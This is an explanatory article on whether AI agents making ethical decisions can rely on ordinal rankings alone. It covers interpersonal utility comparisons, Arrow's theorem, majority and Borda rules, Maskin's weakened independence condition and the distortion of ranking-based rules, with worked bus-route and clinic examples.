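# Ordinal preferences and ethical decisions by AI agents: whether rankings are enough without measuring individual utilities

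## What it means to decide from rankings alone

An ordinal preference ranks options from better to worse without indicating how much better one is than the next. A cardinal utility gives each option a number, and the differences between the numbers indicate which gains are larger. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over which of the two is needed to make a decision that helps some people and harms others.

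The disagreement now matters in practice because software makes many such decisions. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, note that automated systems increasingly allocate road space, water rights and grid capacity, which leaves engineers to make assumptions about what society wants. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that an AI system whose decisions affect more than one person faces a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one decision. Developers usually train AI models on pairwise comparisons, judgments of which of two responses is better, so their preference data are ordinal from the start.

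Ordinal and cardinal utilities differ in which changes to the numbers make no difference. Suppose someone prefers a house to a flat and a flat to a caravan. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A utility is ordinal if its numbers can be transformed by any increasing function, meaning one that always gives a larger output for a larger input. With a cardinal utility, one may only multiply every number by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. That conversion changes the readings, but a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is still twice a rise of 10. In the housing case, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 make the two steps equal, while 100, 2 and 1 make the upper step 98 times the lower, so the two sets represent the same ordinal utility but different cardinal ones. Even a cardinal utility has no single correct set of numbers. Nebel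 (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares it with mass, which kilograms and grams represent equally well.

### Three things called "the ranking"

In ethical AI, "the ranking" can mean three different things. The first is a profile, which lists each affected person's ranking of the outcomes, by preference or by what would be good for that person. The second is a ranking of duties or claims. A designer, or a public the designer consults, may rank avoiding injury above keeping promises, for example. This ranking is a priority order if the higher duty always prevails over the lower. A priority order ranks reasons for acting and doesn't specify which people gain or lose. The third is the overall ranking of options that the agent needs to choose the top one.

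An agent making a single choice among options whose outcomes are certain needs only an overall ranking of those options. Once it knows which one ranks highest, assigning that option a number would not change the choice.

Rankings are enough only in a thin sense, partly because outcomes are often uncertain and partly because an agent usually makes more than one choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) addresses the second point with a short proof. It considers two sets of preferences that agree on the better response to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently. If a model cannot give the best response to every prompt, the two sets favour accepting worse responses on different prompts. Their ordinal data are identical, so no training method that uses only those data can find the best available model for both.

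Even for one choice, someone has to construct the overall ranking. A procedure that constructs it from a profile is called an aggregation rule, and the main question is what information the rule needs as input.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

Suppose an AI agent must choose between routes X and Y for an evening bus. Ann and Ben prefer X, while Cal prefers Y. The two situations below both fit these preferences. For now, we assume that a given utility means the same for all three people.

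| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, route X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Case 1, route Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Case 2, route X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Case 2, route Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In case 1, route Y makes Ann and Ben walk a few minutes, while route X leaves Cal, who cannot walk to the stop, with no way to get to work. Y has the higher total utility. In case 2, Y would leave Ann and Ben with no way to get to work, while X would make Cal walk a little further, so X has the higher total. Ann and Ben rank X first in both cases, and Cal ranks Y first. A majority vote therefore picks X both times and gives up 0.6 of total utility in case 1. A rule that picked Y both times would give up 1.5 in case 2. Any rule that uses only the rankings receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot respond to the difference.

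An agent that wants to protect whoever would be worst off, rather than maximize the total, has the same problem. The worst position is Cal's under X in case 1 and Ann's and Ben's under Y in case 2, so this agent should also choose differently in the two cases. Rankings are enough if Cal comes to prefer X as well, because X is then better for everyone and, by the Pareto principle, an option that is better for everyone is better overall. The problem arises when some people gain and others lose, as happens in most decisions that people regard as ethical questions.

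### Kinds of information

The two most important kinds of information one could add to rankings are level comparisons and difference comparisons. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better or worse off than another. A difference comparison is a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a way to state exactly which of these comparisons an aggregation rule may use. His method specifies which changes to the utility numbers leave the information intact, and requires the rule to give the same answer before and after any such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry sets out the main possibilities, five of which matter here.

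| Information | Changes that leave it intact | Comparisons it allows between people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings | A different increasing function for each person | None |
| Rankings plus level comparisons | One increasing function, the same for everyone | Who is better or worse off |
| Utilities with no comparison across people | A separate positive multiplier and constant for each person | None |
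| Utilities with comparable differences | One positive multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Who gains or loses more |
| Fully comparable utilities | One positive multiplier and one constant for everyone | Both |

The bus route example shows what each kind of information can support. The separate rankings are the same in both cases. Level comparisons distinguish the cases because they identify the worst-off person in each, which is all that a rule such as leximin requires (it prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off). But level comparisons do not support adding up utilities. Replacing 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 wherever they occur in case 1 preserves every judgement about who is better off than whom, but it changes the totals from 1.3 for X and 1.9 for Y to 1.6 for X and 1.1 for Y, so X now has the higher total.

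The third row of the table shows that cardinal measurements of each person's utilities, each on that person's own scale, do not help distinguish the two cases. Case 1 becomes exactly case 2 if Ann's and Ben's numbers are multiplied by 8 and reduced by 3.9, and Cal's are multiplied by 0.125 and increased by 0.3875. Without some link between the scales, the measurements distinguish the cases no better than rankings do. With three or more options, private scales do show whether a person's middle option is closer to their best or their worst, but they still provide no comparison between people. For Ann, Ben and Cal, having some comparison between people therefore matters more than having numbers instead of rankings. Sen makes the same point in general terms in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture. Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no rule based on rankings meets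 a short list of reasonable conditions. Cardinal utilities without comparison between people do not avoid this result, but ordinal comparisons between people do.

Sums are meaningful when differences in utility can be compared between people. In case 1, moving from Y to X gives Ann and Ben 0.1 each while Cal loses 0.8, a net loss of 0.6. Adding a constant to anyone's numbers doesn't change that result, but it does change levels. For example, adding 1 to both of Cal's numbers makes Cal the best off under either route. An agent that considers both the sum and who is worst off therefore needs the information in the last row of the table.

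Nebel objects that Sen's device requires a rule to treat two very different situations alike. If every utility in a profile doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. Nebel also notes that a person can consistently believe that comparisons are possible but morally irrelevant. The table therefore classifies rules by the information they use, which may be less than anyone could know.

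### Why many wanted to avoid the numbers

Doubts about comparing people's utilities are older than the formal theory. In 1871 the economist W. S. Jevons wrote that "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind" (reprinted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). He reasoned that one person's feelings might be a thousand times as strong as another's, and that nobody would ever find out if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling. By 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen were crediting Vilfredo Pareto with showing that observable conduct reveals a scale of preferences but not a particular utility function.

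Robbins (1932) made the best-known case against comparing satisfaction between people. He was responding to an argument, then popular among English economists, that people value extra income less the more they have, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor and a transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that each person values extra income less as their income rises, but denied that this justifies comparisons between people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A does, but if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with B's". Robbins wrote that if someone insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste,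 one could call the opinion hateful but could not refute it.

Robbins granted that people compare each other's satisfactions daily, and that a democracy has good reasons to assume that its citizens have equal capacities for satisfaction. But he considered this assumption a convention or an ethical postulate, with no place in a positive science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) even described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender. Kenneth Arrow took a harder line in 1951, when he founded modern social choice theory on the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The difference matters greatly for a machine that makes ethical decisions, because Robbins's objection leaves comparisons available to ethics, while Arrow's rules them out in both ethics and science.

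Economists who accepted either claim fell back on a weaker standard, which an outcome meets if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* concedes that this standard cannot guide policy. In the bus example, X and Y both meet it, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

A second, practical reason for avoiding numbers is that utilities are hard to measure. When a local grid cannot carry all the solar power that households feed into it, the operator must order some households to cut back. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers how software should share out these cuts. It does not assume that utilities are fully comparable between customers, because this is hard to justify without a detailed calibration of what energy is worth to each of them. Instead, it uses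 utilities that cannot be compared between people.

### Nero and the Romans

Sen replies with the example of the emperor Nero, who may have enjoyed watching Rome burn but gained less than all the other Romans lost together. We can accept this without knowing exactly how Nero's utility compares with anyone else's. Sen calls this intermediate position partial comparability. In case 1 of the bus route example, Ann and Ben together gain 0.2 from X and Cal loses 0.8, so Y has the higher total unless a unit on Ann's and Ben's scales is worth more than four units on Cal's. In case 2, X has the higher total unless a unit on Cal's scale is worth more than sixteen on Ann's and Ben's. An agent with only a rough idea of how the scales relate could therefore decide both cases correctly. It could not decide cases where gains and losses are close, but a mistake there would do less harm.

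John Harsanyi had defended comparing utility between people earlier, in a 1955 paper that Sen singles out for opposing the pessimism that followed Arrow. Harsanyi held that people make these comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He also proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences over lotteries obey the usual axioms of rational choice and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this theorem when they define the welfare that an AI model should maximise. The theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them means deciding how much a unit of one person's utility counts against a unit of another's.

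Sceptics can answer that Nero is an easy case and that confidence about easy cases is no evidence of a method. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts the sceptics' main premise, arguing that all the behaviour we could ever observe fits several incompatible ways of assigning utilities to people. According to the philosopher W. V. Quine, the same is true of translation between languages. People still translate, because long-standing conventions pick out one of the schemes that fit. A convention for utility might assign moral significance to certain states of affairs or tie utility to something observable. List therefore argues that the lack of decisive evidence does not make it impossible to compare people's utilities.

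Conventions can be bad, though. One obvious convention sets everyone's best option at 1 and everyone's worst at 0. In the bus case this gives X a total of 2 and Y a total of 1 both times, so it amounts to a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the moral objection that this convention would count a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Sen doubts that pleasure and desire are the right things to compare at all, since people in lasting poverty often adjust their wishes to what they can get. He would compare how well people are able to live with the resources they have.

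In the most recent work, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) report a broad consensus that comparing people's utilities requires value judgements from outside the rankings. They then ask when purely ordinal preferences would justify treating utilities as if they shared a scale. They look for a change to the state of the world, such as adding *t* units of a particular good, that raises every person's utility by exactly *t*. If there is one, that good can serve as a common unit. Some sets of preferences allow no such unit, and others allow several, in which case the resulting sums can rank the same options differently. Caradonna and Raines say that further economic or ethical considerations must then decide between the units. They don't claim that the numbers match what anyone feels. Their approach still requires a value judgement, though a smaller and more explicit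 one.

An agent that has to act cannot avoid such judgements by declining to compare people's gains and losses. Hall and colleagues observe that any index of fairness already weighs some people's benefits against other people's losses, even if its designer didn't notice. They give three rules for the solar households. The first minimises the total energy lost, so a lost kilowatt-hour counts the same whoever loses it. The second minimises the largest single cut. The third maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each household may still feed in, so no household is ever shut off entirely. Each rule distributes the cuts differently and reflects a view about whose loss matters more.

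Whether rankings are enough also depends on the task. In an election or a committee, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it may be impossible to get more than rankings from participants, and a procedure that takes one ranking from each has an evident claim to fairness. Sen argues that voting methods are poorly suited to judging welfare because they leave out the interests of people who do not vote, and because ballots don't show how one voter's well-being compares with another's. An agent that polls residents about a bus route is doing something close to holding an election, while an agent that decides for people who were never asked, some of them children or too ill to answer, is judging welfare.

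## Combining people's rankings into one decision

Suppose the agent that chooses the evening bus route knows nothing about Ann, Ben and Cal except how they rank the routes. Its designer can still choose from several rules for combining their rankings.

### Acting only on agreement

The most cautious rule applies only the Pareto principle. If all three people rank X above another route Z, the agent does too, and if they disagree about two routes, it leaves that pair unranked. The resulting ranking never contradicts itself, but it often ranks very few pairs. If ten people ranked the options at random, the chance that all ten agreed about a given pair would be 1 in 512.

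An agent that has no recommendation usually leaves things as they are, which favours whoever is already doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who cannot afford to eat. Moving a little money from Peter to Paul makes Peter worse off, so the Pareto principle gives no reason to do it.

Unanimity can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Sen showed that unanimity can also conflict with personal rights. In his example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that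 Lewd does. If each man decides about his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", which ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so respecting their agreement makes the ranking circular. Critics reply that Sen misdescribes what a right is. Before treating a unanimous ranking as final, an agent should at least check whether the ranking rests on a mistake or on a wish to run someone else's life.

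### Following majorities

There is a strong case for majority rule when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when someone changes their vote. In the original choice between X and Y, a rule with these properties must therefore choose X, even when that leaves Cal with no way to get to work. To get a different answer from the same rankings, a designer must favour some residents, favour one of the routes or ignore some changes of vote.

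With three options, majorities can contradict each other, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose a third route, Z, becomes available:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | Z | Y |
| Second choice | Y | X | Z |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X |

Ann and Ben prefer route X to route Y, Ann and Cal prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cal prefer Z to X. Whichever route the agent picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it. If the agent compares the routes two at a time and keeps the one the majority prefers, the order of the comparisons decides the outcome. If it compares X with Y first, X wins but then loses to Z. Starting with Y and Z ends with X, and starting with Z and X ends with Y.

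Of the 216 ways three people can strictly rank three options, 12 produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the proportion rises with more people and options, but that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. A designer therefore cannot assume that cycles will be common or that they will never happen.

### Counting positions

The Borda rule avoids cycles by turning each ranking into points. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In the cycle above, every route gets 3 points, so they all tie.

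The drawback is that adding an option can change which of the others wins. Suppose Ann, Ben and Dee think route X is better than route Y, while Cal and Eli think Y is better. With only these two routes, X wins by 3 points to 2. The bus company then proposes route Z, which is the same as Y but runs five minutes later. Everyone thinks Z is slightly worse than Y.

| | Ann, Ben and Dee (each) | Cal and Eli (each) | Total |
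|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, and nobody prefers Z to Y. An agent that draws up its own list of options could skew the result by including several versions of one option.

People can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. If Ann and Ben falsely put Z above Y, Y's score falls to 5 and X wins with 6. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in 1781, is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

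### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule sometimes produces a cycle, and the Borda rule sometimes changes its ranking of two options because of a third. Arrow asked whether any rule avoids both defects. He considered rules that turn a profile into an overall ranking, and proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

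- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering.** The result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks one option strictly above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If everyone ranks X against Y the same way in two profiles, the overall ranking of X and Y is the same in both.
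- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

One standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any two options, the overall ranking puts one above the other whenever every member of the group does, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. If a decisive group has only one member, that person is a dictator. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

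The proof starts by showing that if a group has power over one pair of options, it has power over all pairs. Suppose a group gets its way on X over Y when everybody outside it prefers Y. Let every member rank X first, Y second and Z third, and let everyone else rank Y above both X and Z. The overall ranking puts X above Y, because the group gets its way, and Y above Z, because everyone agrees. By the ordering condition, it must also put X above Z. The people outside the group could have ranked X and Z either way, and by independence, the position of Y doesn't affect how X ranks against Z. So the group gets its way on X over Z whatever the others think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the group is decisive.

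Any decisive group with two or more members can be split in two. Suppose one part has Ann's ranking from the cycle (X, Y, Z), the other has Ben's (Z, X, Y), and everyone outside the group has Cal's (Y, Z, X). The overall ranking puts X above Y because the whole group prefers X to Y. If it also puts X above Z, the part with Ann's ranking has got its way against everyone else, because nobody else prefers X to Z. If Z is level with or above X, then Z is above Y, and the part with Ben's ranking has got its way against everyone else. Either way, by the spreading argument, one of the parts is decisive on its own. Repeating the split on the decisive part eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

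### One decision or a policy

Arrow's theorem does not make any single decision impossible. Its independence condition compares what a rule does with two different sets of individual rankings, so it does not constrain an agent that only ever sees one set. The economist Ian Little made this objection in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, there will be a new overall ranking, which need not resemble the old one in any particular way.

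A designer writes an agent's procedure for combining rankings before knowing what rankings people will report, and the same procedure may run on thousands of different sets of rankings. Arrow gave essentially this reason for requiring a rule to handle every possible set. His theorem therefore applies to the agent's procedure, though it does not show that any particular decision is wrong.

The theorem also has versions for a single profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, replaced independence with neutrality. If the people who prefer X to Y are exactly those who prefer V to W, the overall ranking must treat the two pairs alike. The impossibility still holds if the one profile contains enough variety. Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality, and the case of Peter and Paul shows why. Each man always prefers to have more money, so the pattern of preferences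 is the same whether the agent takes from a rich Peter to feed a poor Paul or from a poor Peter to enrich a rich Paul. An agent that can see who is rich has a good reason to reject neutrality, but an agent that has only people's rankings has no basis for treating the two transfers differently.

An agent also needs only one option, not a complete ranking, so it could pick X from the cycle among X, Y and Z. But if roadworks then close route Y and the agent follows the majority between X and Z, it switches to Z, even though X is still available and nobody's preferences have changed. Some designers might accept that for a bus route, but it would be harder to defend to a patient who lost a place in a queue to another because a third patient had withdrawn.

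### When preferences line up

One way out is to give up universal domain, because people's rankings often have a structure that rules out cycles. Suppose the options are a last bus at 9, 10 or 11 pm. Ann wants the earliest, Ben wants the latest, and Cal wants 10 but prefers 11 to 9. These rankings are called single-peaked because each person has a favourite time and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Majorities prefer 10 to 9, 10 to 11, and 11 to 9, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences never cycle when an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings, and that the winner is the favourite of the median person, here Cal. For an even number, the designer can add an artificial voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking.

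Discussion may help to produce this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people ranked policies before and after deliberating together. The results fit the idea that deliberation draws people towards a shared dimension, though the encyclopedia says more evidence is needed.

Questions about who gets what usually lack such a dimension. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must divide £90 and each cares only about their own share. Ann and Ben would outvote Cal to replace an equal split with £45 each for themselves. Ann and Cal would then outvote Ben to replace that with £65 for Ann and £25 for Cal. Ben and Cal would then outvote Ann to return to the equal split. Even where rankings are single-peaked, the restriction only guarantees that majority decisions are consistent. Any profile with two options is single-peaked, so the restriction makes no difference to the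 original choice between X and Y.

### Allowing gaps or ties

A designer could instead drop the requirement that the overall ranking be complete and consistent. The Pareto rule already produces an incomplete ranking, because it leaves two options unranked when people disagree about them. If the agent treats each disagreement as a tie, the ranking is complete but inconsistent. Suppose Ann and Ben rank three routes X, Z, Y from best to worst, and Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. Then X ties with Y, and Y ties with Z, yet everyone prefers X to Z.

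Requiring only strict overall preferences to be consistent gains little, as Allan Gibbard proved in 1969. If the other conditions hold, apart from the ban on dictatorship, there is always a group whose members get their way when they all agree, and each member can veto a strict overall preference that goes against their own. If the group is the whole population, every person has a veto and most conflicts end in ties. If it is smaller, everyone else can affect the result only when some of its members are indifferent.

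### Using other options as evidence

Most social choice theorists consider independence the most promising condition to give up. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda rule on this basis. He accepts that independence serves a good purpose, preventing vote splitting. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins because Rubio splits the opposition, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump.

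Maskin argues that independence is stronger than this purpose requires, because it also forbids using any evidence about how strongly people feel. Suppose an observer has no prior information that distinguishes three options. If someone ranks *z* between *x* and *y*, the expected gap in utility between *x* and *y* is larger than if *z* ranks above or below both. For example, if the three utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap is 0.5 between the highest and lowest, but 0.25 between neighbours. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, which allows the overall ranking of *x* and *y* to depend only on how each person ranks the two and how many options each person places between them.

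He then proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets this condition, five others and a continuity requirement. The rule must accept all strict rankings, treat people alike, treat options alike, and respond positively when an option rises in someone's ranking. Also, if several separate groups would each produce the same strict overall ranking, its top option must still come top when the groups combine. Nearly every voting method in use meets these five conditions, so the weakened form of independence is the main condition that sets the Borda rule apart.

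Maskin's proof assumes a continuous population, in which each individual has negligible weight. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) extends the characterisation to a finite number of voters when there are more than three options. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for exactly three options that meet the weakened independence condition and other reasonable requirements but are far from the Borda rule.

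The argument is weakest when the agent knows what the options are. Cal and Eli ranked the later bus Z between Y and X, which on Maskin's reasoning suggests a large gap between Y and X. But Z is almost identical to Y, so anyone who prefers Y to X even slightly would probably put Z between them. Maskin replies that a society choosing its rule in advance does not know which options will come up, so it can treat them as interchangeable. That is reasonable for an election law, but less convincing for an agent that has the list of routes and could notice how similar Y and Z are.

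Maskin prefers inferring the intensity of people's preferences to asking about it, because no experiment can confirm a reported utility and because people have a reason to exaggerate their utilities even when there are only two options. With two options, however, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule, so it can't be used to infer intensity.

### Fair shares without utilities

Rankings can contain much more information when the options are bundles of resources, because the agent can also ask how each person ranks bundles that nobody is proposing. Fleurbaey and Maniquet use such rankings to construct overall rankings of allocations in *Fair social orderings when agents have unequal production skills* (2005) and *Fair social orderings* (2007). They use each person's indifference curves, each of which connects all the bundles that the person considers equally good, without measuring anyone's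 utility or comparing it with anyone else's.

One rule of this kind is to find what percentage of the whole stock each person would consider exactly as good as their own bundle, then rank allocations by the lowest percentage, with higher being better. Suppose there are 10 apples and 10 oranges. In allocation P, Ann has 7 apples and 1 orange, and Ben has 3 apples and 9 oranges. Allocation Q moves one apple and one orange from Ben to Ann. Ann always considers one apple as good as two oranges, so her bundle in P is as good to her as 5 apples and 5 oranges, which is 50% of the stock. Ben's percentages depend on his tastes.

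| | Ann | Ben, if he would swap two apples for one orange | Ben, if he would swap two oranges for one apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation P | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Allocation Q | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If Ben prefers oranges, the lowest percentage is 50% in P and 60% in Q, so the rule ranks Q higher. If he prefers apples, the lowest is 50% in P and 40% in Q, so the rule ranks P higher. Ann prefers Q and Ben prefers P in both cases, so the ranking reverses because of how Ben ranks other bundles, which independence forbids. The rule does satisfy a weaker condition that Fleurbaey recommends, under which the overall ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person considers just as good as either of them.

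This method lets the agent resolve a conflict between Ann and Ben using only rankings, for a reason that most people would recognise as fairness. It also avoids the Borda rule's sensitivity to the list of proposals, because the comparison depends on the total stock and not on which allocations someone suggested. But it needs divisible resources and detailed knowledge of people's trade-offs, which a choice between two bus routes does not provide. It also counts two people as equally well off if each has half of everything, even if one is in constant pain and gets little from any bundle. A designer who thinks that pain should matter must include it in the description of the bundles or use level comparisons, which also allow other ways around Arrow's theorem.

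### Whether comparison has really gone

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that the Borda rule and fair social orderings settle conflicts by comparing facts about people other than their welfare. The Borda rule compares positions in rankings. As Maskin himself notes, one person who ranks *x* two places above *y* exactly cancels two people who each rank *y* one place above *x*. The rule based on percentages of the stock compares those percentages between people. Independence would have blocked both comparisons, and Baccelli argues that giving it up helps only because doing so allows them. The choice is therefore between comparing people's welfare and comparing other facts about them.

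Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already suggested that it might not be very profound to claim that every rule must compare something, since even picking a dictator involves comparing people in some way. Baccelli answers that picking a dictator involves comparing people only by name, which the non-dictatorship condition already excludes. The remaining rules all use substantive information about people that Arrow's conditions together would rule out.

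Baccelli's argument implies that an agent's designer cannot defend the Borda rule as a way of avoiding value judgements, though he does not claim that positions in a ranking are a good or bad basis for ethical decisions. In the example with Ann, Ben, Dee, Cal and Eli, the rule in effect assumed that moving from X to Y would benefit Cal twice as much as it would harm Ann. That may be a sensible guess, but someone should have to defend it. The same applies where the Borda rule is less visible, as in some methods of training language models on pairwise comparisons.

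### A proposal for automated systems

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) applies these ideas to machines that face ethical dilemmas, such as a self-driving car whose brakes fail. It builds on a method that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018. In that method, people compare pairs of outcomes, and software learns a model of each person's preferences and combines the models into one. A voting rule then chooses among the outcomes available in a particular emergency.

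The choice of voting rule would normally matter a great deal. Fioravanti and colleagues give an example in which 4 of every 11 voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, 2 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, 3 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and 2 rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Majorities prefer *a* to each of the others, but *b* wins under the Borda rule, which scores options by their position in each voter's ranking. They also show that seven established voting rules sometimes select one option but not another that beats or ties with it in a majority vote.

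Under their assumptions these disagreements disappear, because the Borda rule and eight rules based on majorities all select the same options. A designer could therefore justify a decision by citing the good properties of many rules at once. The choice is also stable, meaning that removing an option that did not win leaves the winner unchanged. This would be valuable in a car, whose list of options might change slightly from one moment to the next.

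The result depends on Fioravanti and colleagues' assumption that a voter's ranking arises from random utilities, with an independent draw for each option from a well-behaved family of probability distributions, such as normal distributions that differ only in their averages. Each option then has a single number, and comparing two options' numbers determines how they do against each other. These comparisons cannot form a cycle, so the model excludes the profiles that cause problems for voting rules and in effect drops universal domain.

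The assumption is reasonable when people share roughly the same view and differ by chance. It does not suit Ann, Ben and Cal in the majority cycle, because the model could fit their rankings only by making the three routes equally attractive. It would then predict all six possible rankings equally often, although only three occur. If most people in a town can walk to a stop and a few cannot, their rankings will probably form two distinct clusters, which a single average for each route would hide.

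The agent chooses the option with the best score, so the method is less purely ordinal than it first appears. But the score reflects how often people would prefer an option, not how much anyone gains from it, so the agent would still treat the two original bus cases alike.

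## How much welfare can be lost when strength of preference is unknown

A rule that uses only rankings sometimes picks an option with a lower total utility than another, as majority voting does in case 1 of the bus example. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how large this loss can be, called distortion. They assumed that people have cardinal utilities that can be added up, but that the rule uses only the resulting rankings. For any one decision, the loss is expressed as a ratio, which is the highest total utility of any option divided by the total for the option the rule picks. In bus case 1 it is 1.9 divided by 1.3, or about 1.5. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the highest possible total.

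### Two options

Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B, and each person's two utilities add up to 1. Of the 100, 51 value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority picks A, which has a total utility of 26.01, but B's total is 73.99, about 2.8 times as high.

When there are two options and each person's utilities for them sum to 1, the option that loses a majority vote can have at most three times the total utility of the winner. If A wins, at least half of the people prefer it, and each of them values it at 0.5 or more, so A's total is at least a quarter of the number of people. All the utilities together add up to the number of people, so B's total is at most three quarters of that number. The ratio approaches 3 as the majority shrinks towards half, its members become indifferent, and the minority values only B.

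No deterministic rule, meaning one that always makes the same choice from the same rankings, can improve on this. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, explain why with an even split, where the supporters of whichever option the rule picks may be the ones who hardly care. Picking the minority's option doesn't help, because if B's 49 supporters were the indifferent ones, the ratio could reach 3.08. Tossing a coin in the evenly split case secures half of the total utility on average, so the ratio is at most 1.5.

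### More than two options

These figures assume that each person's utilities have the same sum. Suppose instead that 99 people value A at 1 and B at 0, while one person values A at 0 and B at a million. Majority rule chooses A, although B's total utility is about 10,000 times as high, and this ratio could be made arbitrarily large by increasing the last person's utility for B. Rankings don't put people's utilities on a common scale, so a bound requires an assumption that does, as Shah explains in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026). The usual assumption is that each person's utilities sum to 1.

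Even with this assumption, the worst case gets much worse as options are added. In an example adapted from *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025), an agent must choose one of five sites for a clinic on behalf of 100 people. Sites A, B, C and D are each the first choice of 25 people, and everyone ranks E second. If the agent picks E, that site may be worth nothing to anyone, because people may care only about their first choice. If it picks A, the 25 people who rank A first may value all five sites at 0.2, while the other 75 value each of their top two at 0.5. A's total is then 5 and E's is 42.5, a ratio of 8.5. With *m* options, the same construction gives a ratio of 1 + *m*(*m* − 2)/2, which is 41 for ten options. The distortion of any deterministic rule therefore grows at least in proportion to *m*².

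The plurality rule, which picks the option with the most first choices, achieves this rate. At least 1/*m* of the people rank its winner first, and each of them values it at 1/*m* or more. Among *n* people its total is therefore at least *n*/*m*², and no option can have a total above *n*. The Borda rule has no bound. In the clinic example it picks E, which gets 300 points when no other site can get more than 250, even though E may be worthless. Alipour and Goyal (2026) observe in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such results have limited the measure's influence on the design of voting systems, since plurality ignores most of each ranking and is prone to vote splitting.

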